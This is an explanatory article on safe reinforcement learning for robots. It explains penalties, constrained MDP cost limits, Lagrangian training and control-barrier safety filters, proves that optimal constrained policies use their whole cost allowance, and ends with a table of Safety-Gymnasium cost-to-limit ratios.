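# How optimization pushes learned robot policies to the limits of their safety constraints

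## Rewards, constraints and safety filters in robot learning

In robot learning, a robot's behavior comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a number called the reward after every step and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. By itself, this procedure does not stop a robot from running into people or overheating its motors, so designers add safety constraints. A policy trained to maximize reward then tends to go as far as a constraint allows and to put strain on whatever the constraint does not measure. These effects depend a good deal on the form of the constraint, which is commonly a penalty in the reward, a separate cost with a limit,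 or a filter that overrides unsafe actions.

### From the simulator to the robot

Robot policies usually learn in a simulator, because trial and error takes many trials and most of the early ones go badly. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in 4,096 parallel simulated environments. The network set target positions for the 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, they used domain randomization, varying the simulated conditions at random so that the policy could not come to rely on one version of them. The policy was then used on the real G1 with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer, and the robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs.

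A wheeled robot is easier to reason about, and the Car robot in Safety Gym is a standard one in the benchmark literature. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms for testing safe reinforcement learning. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Some of the rooms contain hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through without resistance. The simulator only records that it did. The simulator also rearranges the room at the start of every episode (one run from start to finish), so a policy can't memorize a route.

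Suppose such a robot has one forbidden circle between it and its goal and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only two routes. The straight route takes it through the circle for 40 time steps. The detour avoids the circle but takes longer, which reduces the reward by 2 units. Training on reward alone will produce a policy that drives through the circle every time.

### A penalty in the reward

The simplest remedy is a penalty subtracted from the reward for each step of unwanted behavior. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022) used a weight of 0.025 per unsafe event for Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks. At that weight, the wheeled robot loses 40 × 0.025 = 1 unit by crossing the circle, which is less than it would lose by taking the detour, so it crosses. At a weight of 0.1, it would lose 4 units by crossing, so it goes around. The switch comes at 0.05, but a designer can't know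 that in advance without knowing the value of each route.

Ray and colleagues argued more generally that designers cannot work out the right penalty for a safety requirement before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behavior, while one that is too severe may prevent the policy from learning anything. Even a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end does not keep the robot safe during training.

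Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that in some problems no penalty weight works. Their example is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε, with ε less than 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If a penalty c·sin x replaces the constraint, then for every c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. For every c above 1 the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than required but gives the worst possible value of cos x. No c gives the right solution. More generally, they argue that a penalty weight sets a rate of exchange between performance and safety, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product.

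A penalty for unsafe steps lowers a policy's total reward, but the policy can offset the loss by earning enough reward elsewhere. The penalty also applies only during training, because the finished robot runs the network without the reward function.

### A cost with a limit

The second approach keeps safety out of the reward altogether. A cost function assigns a number to each unsafe step, separately from the reward; Safety Gym's default is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in expectation, that is, on average over many episodes, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The designer chooses a cost limit d, and the problem becomes

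maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that dates back to work by the mathematician Eitan Altman in 1999. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard formulation of the field. Recent theoretical papers, such as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discount later steps so that future costs count for less, while Ray and colleagues added up the costs of an episode without discounting.

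Safety Gym experiments customarily use a limit of 25, which *ROSARL* (2023) adopted from Ray and colleagues for its comparison methods. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot can spend 2.5 percent of its time in forbidden circles.

But the constraint applies only to the average cost. The robot with two routes could take the straight one in five of every eight episodes and the detour in the other three. Its cost would be 40 in most episodes and 0 in the rest, so the expected cost would be exactly 25 and the policy would satisfy the CMDP's constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues mention random mixing of this kind as a way to meet cost bounds exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also break a constraint at particular steps within an episode while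 its total cost stays below the threshold.

For some hazards, an average is the wrong thing to bound. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit even once can do irreversible damage. A designer can tighten the CMDP by instead bounding the probability of a high total cost, the mean cost of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state. Most work on the subject still bounds the expected total cost.

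To solve a CMDP, algorithms commonly turn the limit back into a penalty, with the difference that the weight now moves. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and it works as a price on cost. The algorithm looks for the policy and the price that solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For any fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step. The algorithm improves the policy on that reward for a while, measures the cost, and then corrects the price:

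λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the robot averages 60 unsafe steps against a limit of 25, the price goes up by 35η. If it averages 10, the price comes down by 15η, though never below zero. Ramirez and colleagues observe that the fixed penalty is simply the special case η = 0. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, the comparison is with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

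The robot with two routes shows the effect of adjusting the penalty per unit of cost. When the penalty is below 0.05, the policy always crosses the circle, and its cost of 40 exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. When the penalty is above 0.05, the policy always takes the detour, and its cost of 0 is below the limit, so the penalty falls. The penalty therefore hovers around 0.05, where both routes are worth the same and the limit alone determines how often the robot takes each. Even in this example, a policy that maximizes reward has an incentive to use all the cost the limit allows.

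The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with the Lagrangian method may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method should not be confused with a hard safety filter. Like a penalty, the cost limit shapes the policy only during training. The finished robot does not track costs unless an engineer adds a separate monitor.

### A safety filter

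A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and leaves the objective unchanged. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a constraint. Aerospace engineers also use the term run-time assurance (Hobbs and Feron, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the filter into three parts: a monitor that measures how much safety margin remains, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. The filter is meant to keep the constraint satisfied at every step, whereas a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) only requires it to be satisfied on average.

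Checking for violations only as they occur would be too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that some actions break no constraint now but lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a heavy robot approaching the circle at two meters per second from ten centimeters away has not yet broken a constraint, but it will not stop in time.

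The filter therefore needs a description of which states are acceptable and a way to slow the robot down before it leaves them. The acceptable states form the safe set, which contains every state x for which some function h(x) is zero or more. For a round robot and a round zone, Yang and colleagues define h as the distance between the two centers minus the two radii, which is the gap between the robot and the zone. It is positive when the robot is outside the zone, zero when the robot touches the edge, and negative when the robot overlaps the zone. The states with h(x) = 0 form the boundary of the safe set.

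Some researchers use "safe set" more strictly. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines it as the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure despite any disturbance within given bounds. The two meanings are equivalent for a robot that can change its velocity instantly and faces no disturbances. They differ for the heavy robot, so its designer has to make h depend on speed as well as position.

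What slows the robot down is a control barrier function (CBF). A function h qualifies as one if the robot always has some available action that keeps h from falling too fast, where "too fast" depends on how much of h is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

with α a positive constant that the designer picks. Take α = 1 per second. Half a meter from the zone, the robot may close the gap at up to 0.5 meters per second; at ten centimeters, at 0.1; at the boundary it may not approach at all, though it may still slide along the edge or back away. Under this rule h can shrink no faster than the exponential curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A real controller works in discrete steps, and for that case Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an error term that becomes negligible as the steps get short.

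If the action is simply the robot's velocity v, then dh/dt equals the dot product of v with the gradient of h, which is the direction in which the gap grows fastest. Call that gradient a, and write b = −αh. The CBF condition is now a single linear inequality, a·v ≥ b. The filter should output the velocity closest to the proposed one that satisfies it, and for one linear constraint this has an exact solution that needs no numerical optimization:

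- if a·v ≥ b, keep the proposed velocity v;
- otherwise, use v + (b − a·v)a/|a|².

Suppose the zone lies straight ahead, 0.3 meters away, and α is again 1. The gap grows fastest when the robot moves backward, so a = (−1, 0), and b = −0.3. The policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 meters per second forward and 0.2 sideways, v = (0.8, 0.2). Then a·v = −0.8, which is less than −0.3, so the correction is 0.5 × (−1, 0) and the robot moves at (0.3, 0.2). The filter cut its forward speed to the maximum allowed at this distance and left its sideways speed unchanged.

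The formula assumes a robot that can move in any direction, which Safety Gym's Car cannot do. On a real robot with two driven wheels, a lower-level controller has to convert the filtered velocity into wheel speeds. When the room has several zones, Yang and colleagues take h to be the smallest of the gaps, which leaves one constraint. To enforce two constraints separately, the method in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) corrects for one violated constraint, checks whether the result violates the other, and solves for both together if it does. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, warns that with several constraints, a closed-form correction for the violated ones may not give the closest allowed action.

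The guarantee also holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set, moves as the equations predict, and the filter has an accurate estimate of its position. Delay alone can make that estimate wrong. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy takes 100 milliseconds to compute its actions, so even the first action is based on an observation 100 milliseconds old. If a filter relied on the same observation, a robot moving at one meter per second would be ten centimeters past its estimated position.

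Engineers can run a filter during training, during use, or both. A filter in training prevents the worst accidents while the policy is still learning, and Yang and colleagues removed theirs before moving the humanoid out of simulation. The risk is filter dependence, in which a policy trained with a filter becomes less safe or performs worse without it. In the example above, the filter changes forward proposals of 0.4 and 4 meters per second to the same 0.3. Cao and colleagues note that such many-to-one corrections make it harder for training to distinguish one unsafe proposal from another.

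### The cost limit and the boundary of the safe set

The cost limit d and the boundary h(x) = 0 are different kinds of limit, though they can both be described as the edge of what the designer allows. The cost limit applies to a policy over many episodes, and Safety Gym measures it in unsafe steps. The boundary is a place in the room, and the robot is at some distance from it at every moment.

A policy can use all of the cost limit and rarely be at the boundary. For example, the robot that drives through the middle of the circle in five episodes out of eight has an expected cost of 25, the full limit. It crosses the circle's boundary only when entering and leaving, and in the other three episodes it can stay as far away as it likes.

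Conversely, a route can satisfy the constraint and still leave almost no margin for error. A third route might follow the rim of the circle for 200 steps, with no visible gap, but never enter it. Its cost is zero, well below the limit of 25, so Lagrangian training would let the penalty multiplier fall to zero. Yet if a wheel slipped by a centimeter, the robot would enter the forbidden zone.

The filter can correct the robot before it reaches the boundary. In the worked example, the CBF condition cut the robot's speed while it was still 30 centimeters away.

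When the designer sets the cost limit d to zero, the robot may not take any unsafe step. The shortest permitted way around a circular zone then runs along its edge, so the policy with the most reward reaches the cost limit and also keeps no safety margin. With any larger limit, a cost close to d does not indicate how far the robot stays from the zones. Safety Gym's default cost function does not measure this distance, since it returns 0 both for a robot one millimeter outside a circle and for one on the other side of the room.

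## Why the best constrained policy uses the whole allowance

In the two-route example, the policy's expected cost ended up equal to its limit. This follows from a general property of CMDPs, not from the particular numbers or training algorithm. If every policy that would earn the most reward without the limit has a cost above the limit d, then every best policy that satisfies the limit has an expected cost of exactly d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an August preprint, using a linear-programming view of CMDPs taken from Altman. The "boundary" in their title is the cost limit, J_c = d. A separate geometric argument leads to a similar result for the boundary of the safe set.

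### Two routes that both have a cost

Change the example so that both routes pass through some forbidden ground. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. A policy that always takes the fast route breaks the limit. One that always takes the slow route satisfies it with 15 units to spare. If the robot takes the fast route in a share p of its episodes, then

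expected reward = 6 + 4p and expected cost = 10 + 30p.

Reward rises with p, so the best p is 1/2, the largest value that satisfies the limit. At that value, the policy's reward is 8 and its cost is exactly 25.

Along this mix, each extra unit of cost adds 4/30, or about 0.13, units of reward, so if the designer raises the limit to 26, the best reward rises to about 8.13. The Lagrange multiplier stays near the same value, 4/30.

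The best policy can still use the whole allowance when the robot is given a better route. For example, a third route might earn 8.5 at a cost of 20, which beats the half-and-half mix on both counts. A policy that always took it would leave 5 units unused. The optimal policy takes the new route in three episodes out of four and the fast one in the rest, for an expected reward of 8.875 and an expected cost of 25 again. A designer who sets d as an emergency ceiling, hoping that the usual cost will be far lower, should therefore expect an average cost of d.

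### Describing a policy by where the robot spends its time

The general proof uses the occupancy measure of a policy. For every state s and action a, it gives the amount of time the robot spends in s taking a. Fan and colleagues use the discounted form,

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t, γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. For tasks that end after a set number of steps, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) instead counts the expected visits to each state and action at each step.

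A policy's total reward is the time it spends on each state-action pair multiplied by the reward for that pair, summed over all pairs (the discounted form is also divided by 1 − γ). Total cost is calculated the same way. Both J_r and J_c are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so if the robot spends its time according to a half-and-half blend of two policies, its reward and cost are halfway between theirs. In the two-route example, the half-and-half policy makes an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 visits to unsafe states per episode. Each visit has a cost of 1, so the average total cost is 25.

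A policy's expected reward and expected safety cost are not linear in its action probabilities. Suppose a corridor has two junctions, and the robot earns a reward only if it goes straight at both. A policy that goes straight with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability p², so doubling p from 0.4 to 0.8 quadruples the expected reward. If the robot uses a policy that always goes straight in half the episodes and one that always turns off in the other half, it succeeds half the time. If a designer instead averages the two policies' action probabilities, the robot goes straight with probability 0.5 at each junction and succeeds only a quarter of the time.

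A single policy can still reproduce the blend. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the time the robot spends on that action in that state under the blend, divided by the total time it spends in the state. In the blend, the robot goes straight on half its visits to the first junction. It reaches the second junction only in episodes where it goes straight at both, so it always goes straight there. A policy that goes straight with probability 0.5 at the first junction and 1 at the second has the same occupancy measure as the blend, and it doesn't need to remember which policy it is following. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses this kind of calculation to recover an optimal policy from an optimal occupancy measure.

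The proof needs the set of occupancy measures to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this property essential for analyzing CMDPs and also rewrites the CMDP as a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the numbers ρ(s,a), which cannot be negative and must keep the total cost within the limit. They must also conserve flow, meaning that the time the robot spends in a state has to match how often it starts there or arrives from elsewhere.

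With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. The cost limit cuts off part of this solid. If the cut removes every point with the highest reward, the best remaining points lie on the cut. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) considers problems with undiscounted totals and J constraints. It shows that, under mild conditions, some mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is optimal, so two are enough when there is one cost limit.

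### The proof

The theorem covers CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. The policy can be any stationary one, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The theorem assumes that at least one policy satisfies the cost limit and that every policy that would maximize reward without the limit exceeds it. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some best policy within the limit, π*, leaves part of the allowance unused, so that J_c(π*) < d.
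2. Take any policy π_r that maximizes reward without regard to cost. By the second condition, J_c(π_r) > d.
3. π_r must earn strictly more than π*. It cannot earn less, because it is a maximizer. If it earned the same, π* would itself be an unconstrained maximizer within the limit, which the second condition excludes.
4. Blend the two occupancy measures, with weight w on π_r and 1 − w on π*. By convexity, some policy has this blend as its occupancy measure.
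5. By linearity, the new policy earns (1 − w)J_r(π*) + wJ_r(π_r), which is more than J_r(π*) for any w above zero.
6. Its cost is (1 − w)J_c(π*) + wJ_c(π_r). This stays within the limit as long as w is no larger than (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), which is a positive number because π* has allowance left.
7. So there is a policy within the limit that earns more than π*. But π* was supposed to be the best one, so J_c(π*) must equal d.

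In the example, always taking the slow route is suboptimal. Putting a weight of 0.1 on the fast route gives a higher reward, 6.4, and its cost of 13 is within the limit of 25. The largest permissible weight on the fast route is (25 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 1/2.

The argument assumes only that the designer limits an expected total cost and that policies can be blended, so it isn't specific to robots, neural networks or what the cost measures.

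### What the average leaves open

In the half-and-half solution, half the episodes have a cost of 40, well above the limit of 25, and no episode has a cost of 25. The solution is still correct because the limit applies only to the average cost.

Lagrangian training does not narrow this spread. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the update to the multiplier depends only on the gap between the mean cost and the limit, so two policies with the same mean produce the same update however their costs are spread over episodes. They propose also checking the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. On the navigation task PointGoal1, policies they trained with a standard algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, had a mean cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

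If the designer of the two-route robot applied the limit of 25 to the worst tenth instead, the robot could take the fast route in at most 5 percent of episodes. Half of the worst tenth would then cost 40 and the other half 10, for an average of exactly 25. The reward would be 6.2 and the mean cost 11.5. This is a much safer policy, and it too uses everything the constraint allows. (The theorem does not cover this case, because the average of the worst tenth is not linear in the occupancy measure.)

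The robot stops short of the limit only when the limit applies to every episode. That rules out the fast route, so the robot always takes the slow one, which uses 10 of the 25 units allowed. The remaining 15 units stay unused because no available route uses between 10 and 25.

### How unused allowance becomes reward during training

The theorem identifies the best policy, but training proceeds by small changes to a network's weights. Fan and colleagues prove a local version that applies at this scale. Let g_r be the gradient of expected reward with respect to the weights, that is, the direction of change in which reward grows fastest, and let g_c be the same for expected cost. Suppose the current policy has an unused allowance of u = d − J_c. Moving the weights along g_c, just far enough to use a fraction β of that allowance, changes the reward by approximately

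βu · (g_r·g_c) / |g_c|².

The sign of the change in reward depends on the dot product of the reward gradient g_r and the cost gradient g_c. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the dot product is positive and the robot gains reward while staying within the limit. The approximation's error grows with the square of the unused allowance u, so the result holds only when u is small enough and reward and cost vary smoothly with the weights.

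The two-route policy has a single adjustable number, p, with g_r = 4 and g_c = 30. At p = 0.2, its reward is 6.8 and its cost is 16, which leaves 9 units of the allowance unused. Using half of those units raises the reward by 4.5 × (4 × 30)/900 = 0.6. Direct calculation gives the same increase, since raising p to 0.35 brings the reward to 7.4 and the cost to 20.5.

An ordinary training algorithm follows g_r, not g_c, but the same dot product determines how the cost changes along g_r. When it is positive, each small step along g_r increases both reward and cost, so the policy drifts toward the limit as a side effect of getting better at its task. This can happen even if the network does not represent the limit. Lagrangian training adds to the drift by lowering the penalty while the cost is under the limit.

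Sometimes the gradients of reward and unsafe steps point in opposing directions, so the same change to the policy can raise reward and reduce unsafe steps. For example, a robot that steers badly may wander into forbidden circles and also take a long time to reach its goal. Better steering improves both its safety and its speed, and using more of the allowance would not help. Safety and speed begin to conflict once the robot drives well enough that its remaining unsafe steps save time.

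Fan and colleagues also built a training algorithm that deliberately pushes the cost toward the limit d, from above or below. On one navigation task, it earned more reward than two methods that stopped well inside the limit. When their idealized algorithm stops changing the weights, g_r is a multiple of g_c. If that multiple is positive, any small change to the weights that increases reward also increases cost.

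### The shortest path touches the obstacle

The theorem gives no information about the distance between the robot and a hazard. For that, consider a point-sized robot that has to travel between two points on opposite sides of a disc. The disc has a radius of 1 meter and each point is 5 meters from its center. A straight line would be 10 meters long but would pass through the middle of the disc. The shortest path that stays out runs straight until it touches the disc, follows the rim for a short way, and leaves in a straight line again. For a disc of radius r its length is

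L(r) = 2√(25 − r²) + 2r·arcsin(r/5),

with the angle in radians. For r = 1 this gives 10.20 meters. If the designer wants a margin of 0.2 meters, the robot has to treat the disc as if its radius were 1.2, and the path becomes 10.29 meters long. The margin costs 9 centimeters, less than 1 percent of the trip.

Most people would accept an extra 9 centimeters of path for 20 centimeters of clearance. But if the reward depends only on the length of the path and the constraint only forbids entering the disc, the clearance adds nothing to the reward and the extra length reduces it, so the best path has no margin.

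Even a small margin lengthens the path. The derivative of L is 2·arcsin(r/5), which is about 0.40 at r = 1, so the first centimeter of margin adds about 4 millimeters. Reducing the margin therefore keeps shortening the path by about 4 millimeters per centimeter all the way to contact. In many other optimization problems, the last bit of improvement is tiny, and an optimizer loses little by stopping early.

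Motion-planning researchers knew about this long before robots learned by trial and error. In *Shortest-Path Roadmaps*, a section of his textbook, LaValle (2020) notes that shortest paths tend to graze the corners of obstacles and that searching for them conflicts directly with staying as far away as possible. If contact is forbidden, he adds, no shortest path exists, because any path that stays clear can be shortened by passing closer. A planner then has to shift the path slightly off the obstacle, and the extra length can be as small as one likes. A ban on contact therefore does not produce a useful margin. In the disc example, a gap of 1 millimeter satisfies the ban and lengthens the path by 0.4 millimeters.

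A path with zero margin is safe only if the robot follows it exactly. The designer can enforce a margin by enlarging the forbidden zone, and the best path will then run along the edge of the enlarged zone.

### When the results fail

A limit doesn't change the robot's behavior if the robot would satisfy it anyway. If the designer of the two-route robot sets d at 45, the robot takes the fast route every time, at a cost of 40, and leaves 5 units unused because using them wouldn't increase its reward. Similarly, if the disc's center lies 3 meters to the side of the straight line, the robot drives straight and passes the disc with 2 meters to spare. An optimal policy can also leave some of the allowance unused when the routes earn the same reward. If both earned 10, always taking the slow one would satisfy the limit and earn as much as any unconstrained policy, so it would be optimal at a cost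 of 10.

The theorem also compares all stationary policies, but a given network can represent only some of them. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if some setting of the network's weights earns as much as the best constrained policy of any kind. Otherwise the best setting may use less than the whole allowance. The simplest case is a ban on randomness, which forces the two-route robot to always take the slow route. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a practical reason for such a ban, which is that people don't want a self-driving car to change lanes at random. It also notes that computing the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

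In practice, requiring the policy to be deterministic may not leave much of the allowance unused. Because Safety Gym's layouts vary, a deterministic policy could take the fast route in some rooms and the slow route in others and still have an average cost close to 25.

Stationary policies are sufficient for an ordinary CMDP, but they can be too narrow when the designer adds separate limits for parts of the task. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the best stationary policy has a value of zero, while a policy that uses the robot's history has a positive value within the same limits.

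Training may also fail to find the optimum. As the multiplier fluctuates, the two-route robot switches between always taking the slow route and always taking the fast one. If an engineer stops training at an arbitrary moment, the finished policy may incur a cost of 10 in every episode or 40 in every episode.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and should spend as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. When the weights (the multipliers) on both requirements are exactly 1, every policy earns the same weighted reward, so maximizing it doesn't single out the right policy. With any other weights, the policies that maximize the weighted reward break at least one requirement. Over 400,000 short training runs, a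 standard method kept switching between such policies. Its behavior met the requirements on average over time, but its policy never settled on the solution. The researchers instead make the multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating them while the robot operates, so that it makes up for past shortfalls.

Noise in training can also keep a policy from learning to pass as close to an obstacle as the constraint allows. Giving up the entire 20-centimeter margin in the disc example shortens the path by less than 1 percent, and a noisy training run may end before the policy achieves so small a gain. With longer training, such a policy could lose its margin.

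Finally, the reward may already include a bonus for distance from the obstacle. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit per meter of path and receives a bonus for each meter of clearance at the closest point. The robot keeps a margin only if the bonus exceeds the reward it loses by taking a longer path, which is about 0.40 units per meter for the first bit of margin. With a bonus of 0.3 the robot still grazes the disc, while with 0.485 it keeps 20 centimeters of clearance. The bonus needed depends on the geometry, though. Around a larger disc, with a radius of 2 meters, the robot loses about 0.82 units per meter for the first bit of margin, so a bonus of 0.485 produces no clearance.

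## How close to the cost limit trained policies end up

According to the theorem, the best policy's cost equals the limit, but training may produce a policy whose cost is different. Benchmark results show how close trained policies get, because researchers publish each policy's average cost along with the limit. If cost divided by limit is 1, the policy is exactly at the limit. In a large set of results from 2023, this ratio is typically close to 1 on navigation tasks, but it ranges from 0 to 5.5 for individual policies.

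### The benchmarks and their tasks

Besides Car, Ray and colleagues gave Safety Gym two other robots, Point, which has one actuator for turning and one for moving forward or backward, and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The robot has to reach a marked spot in the Goal task, move a box to a marked spot in Push, and press the highlighted button in Button. It gets a small reward for progress toward the target, and a large reward and a new target for each success. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hazards often lie in the robot's way, and it senses them through a coarse imitation of lidar. The number at the end of a task's name, as in PointGoal1, is the difficulty level, which sets the number and type of hazards.

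The suite has 18 benchmark environments, plus nine for checking whether a robot can do the task, regardless of safety. Ray and colleagues also trained policies without constraints to confirm that doing the task well does not automatically make a robot safe.

They recommend judging an algorithm by the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost over all of training. The average over training can hide violations of the limit. If the two-route robot's policy alternates between costs of 10 and 40 during training, its average is 25, which equals the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, instead add up only the excess over the limit, so each update at a cost of 40 adds 15 and the updates at 10 don't offset it.

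In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on a current version of its physics simulator. They added two robots, a four-legged Ant and a Racecar with realistic steering, and two relevant kinds of task. In Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for circling, but part of the circle lies beyond a line it may not cross. In velocity tasks, walking, hopping and swimming robots earn more reward the faster they move, but each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. The researchers also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and tested them on 54 environments with the usual cost limit of 25.

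### Final cost divided by the limit

The table uses results from Ji and colleagues to give the ratio for 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, and CPPO-PID uses a more elaborate rule to adjust it. CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS instead build the constraint into each update, typically by projecting the policy back toward policies that satisfy it.

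Plain entries are below the limit (under 0.80), bold entries are near it (0.80 to 1.20, or within five unsafe steps of 25), and italic entries are above it.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | RCPO | CPPO-PID | CPO | PCPO | CUP | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntButton1 | *4.42* | **0.86** | *1.95* | *2.07* | 0.70 | *4.01* | **1.01** | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| AntCircle1 | *16.81* | *2.56* | **1.05** | **1.04** | *1.90* | **1.07** | *1.87* | **0.82** | *1.22* |
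| AntGoal1 | *1.81* | **0.94** | 0.74 | 0.78 | *1.94* | 0.55 | 0.42 | *1.33* | 0.67 |
| AntPush1 | *1.90* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| CarButton1 | *16.09* | 0.47 | **1.08** | *1.73* | 0.40 | *1.75* | *1.90* | *5.50* | *1.21* |
| CarCircle1 | *8.42* | **0.82** | *2.77* | *3.11* | *1.79* | *3.13* | *1.99* | **1.04** | **1.12** |
| CarGoal1 | *2.38* | 0.39 | **1.09** | **0.86** | *2.47* | *1.63* | *1.42* | 0.63 | **0.93** |
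| CarPush1 | *7.16* | 0.78 | 0.70 | *1.42* | 0.47 | **1.14** | *2.36* | **0.95** | 0.36 |
| DoggoButton1 | *7.57* | 0.03 | *1.27* | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | *3.68* |
| DoggoCircle1 | *33.14* | 0.46 | *1.37* | *1.32* | *2.16* | *1.22* | 0.55 | *2.04* | *4.49* |
| DoggoGoal1 | *2.28* | 0.00 | 0.69 | *2.08* | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | **0.90** | *1.27* |
| DoggoPush1 | *1.31* | 0.00 | 0.78 | *1.55* | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | *3.40* |
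| PointButton1 | *6.06* | *1.32* | *1.29* | **1.13** | **0.84** | *1.61* | *2.19* | *1.26* | *1.53* |
| PointCircle1 | *8.10* | **0.93** | *1.35* | *1.42* | *2.09* | *1.74* | *2.26* | 0.62 | **0.89** |
| PointGoal1 | *1.93* | *1.50* | **0.91** | **0.99** | **1.05** | **1.10** | **0.82** | 0.73 | *1.32* |
| PointPush1 | *2.31* | *1.33* | **1.00** | **0.94** | 0.35 | **0.80** | *1.25* | **0.80** | *2.51* |
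| RacecarButton1 | *13.73* | *1.94* | *1.77* | **1.19** | *2.06* | *2.44* | *1.82* | *5.23* | *3.37* |
| RacecarCircle1 | *15.87* | *1.90* | *2.18* | *2.07* | *1.33* | **0.81** | *2.87* | *3.53* | *2.11* |
| RacecarGoal1 | *4.26* | 0.51 | 0.77 | **0.83** | **1.07** | *2.58* | 0.24 | *1.22* | 0.62 |
| RacecarPush1 | *2.34* | 0.00 | *1.79* | *1.92* | *2.87* | 0.13 | 0.18 | *3.79* | *2.04* |
| AntVel | *38.33* | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 0.60 |
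| HalfCheetahVel | *36.77* | 0.00 | **1.01** | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| HopperVel | *22.00* | **0.89** | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| HumanoidVel | *38.42* | 0.76 | *2.38* | **0.82** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.80** | **0.93** |
| SwimmerVel | *6.61* | **1.11** | **0.84** | **0.90** | **0.92** | **0.82** | 0.69 | **0.96** | *1.30* |
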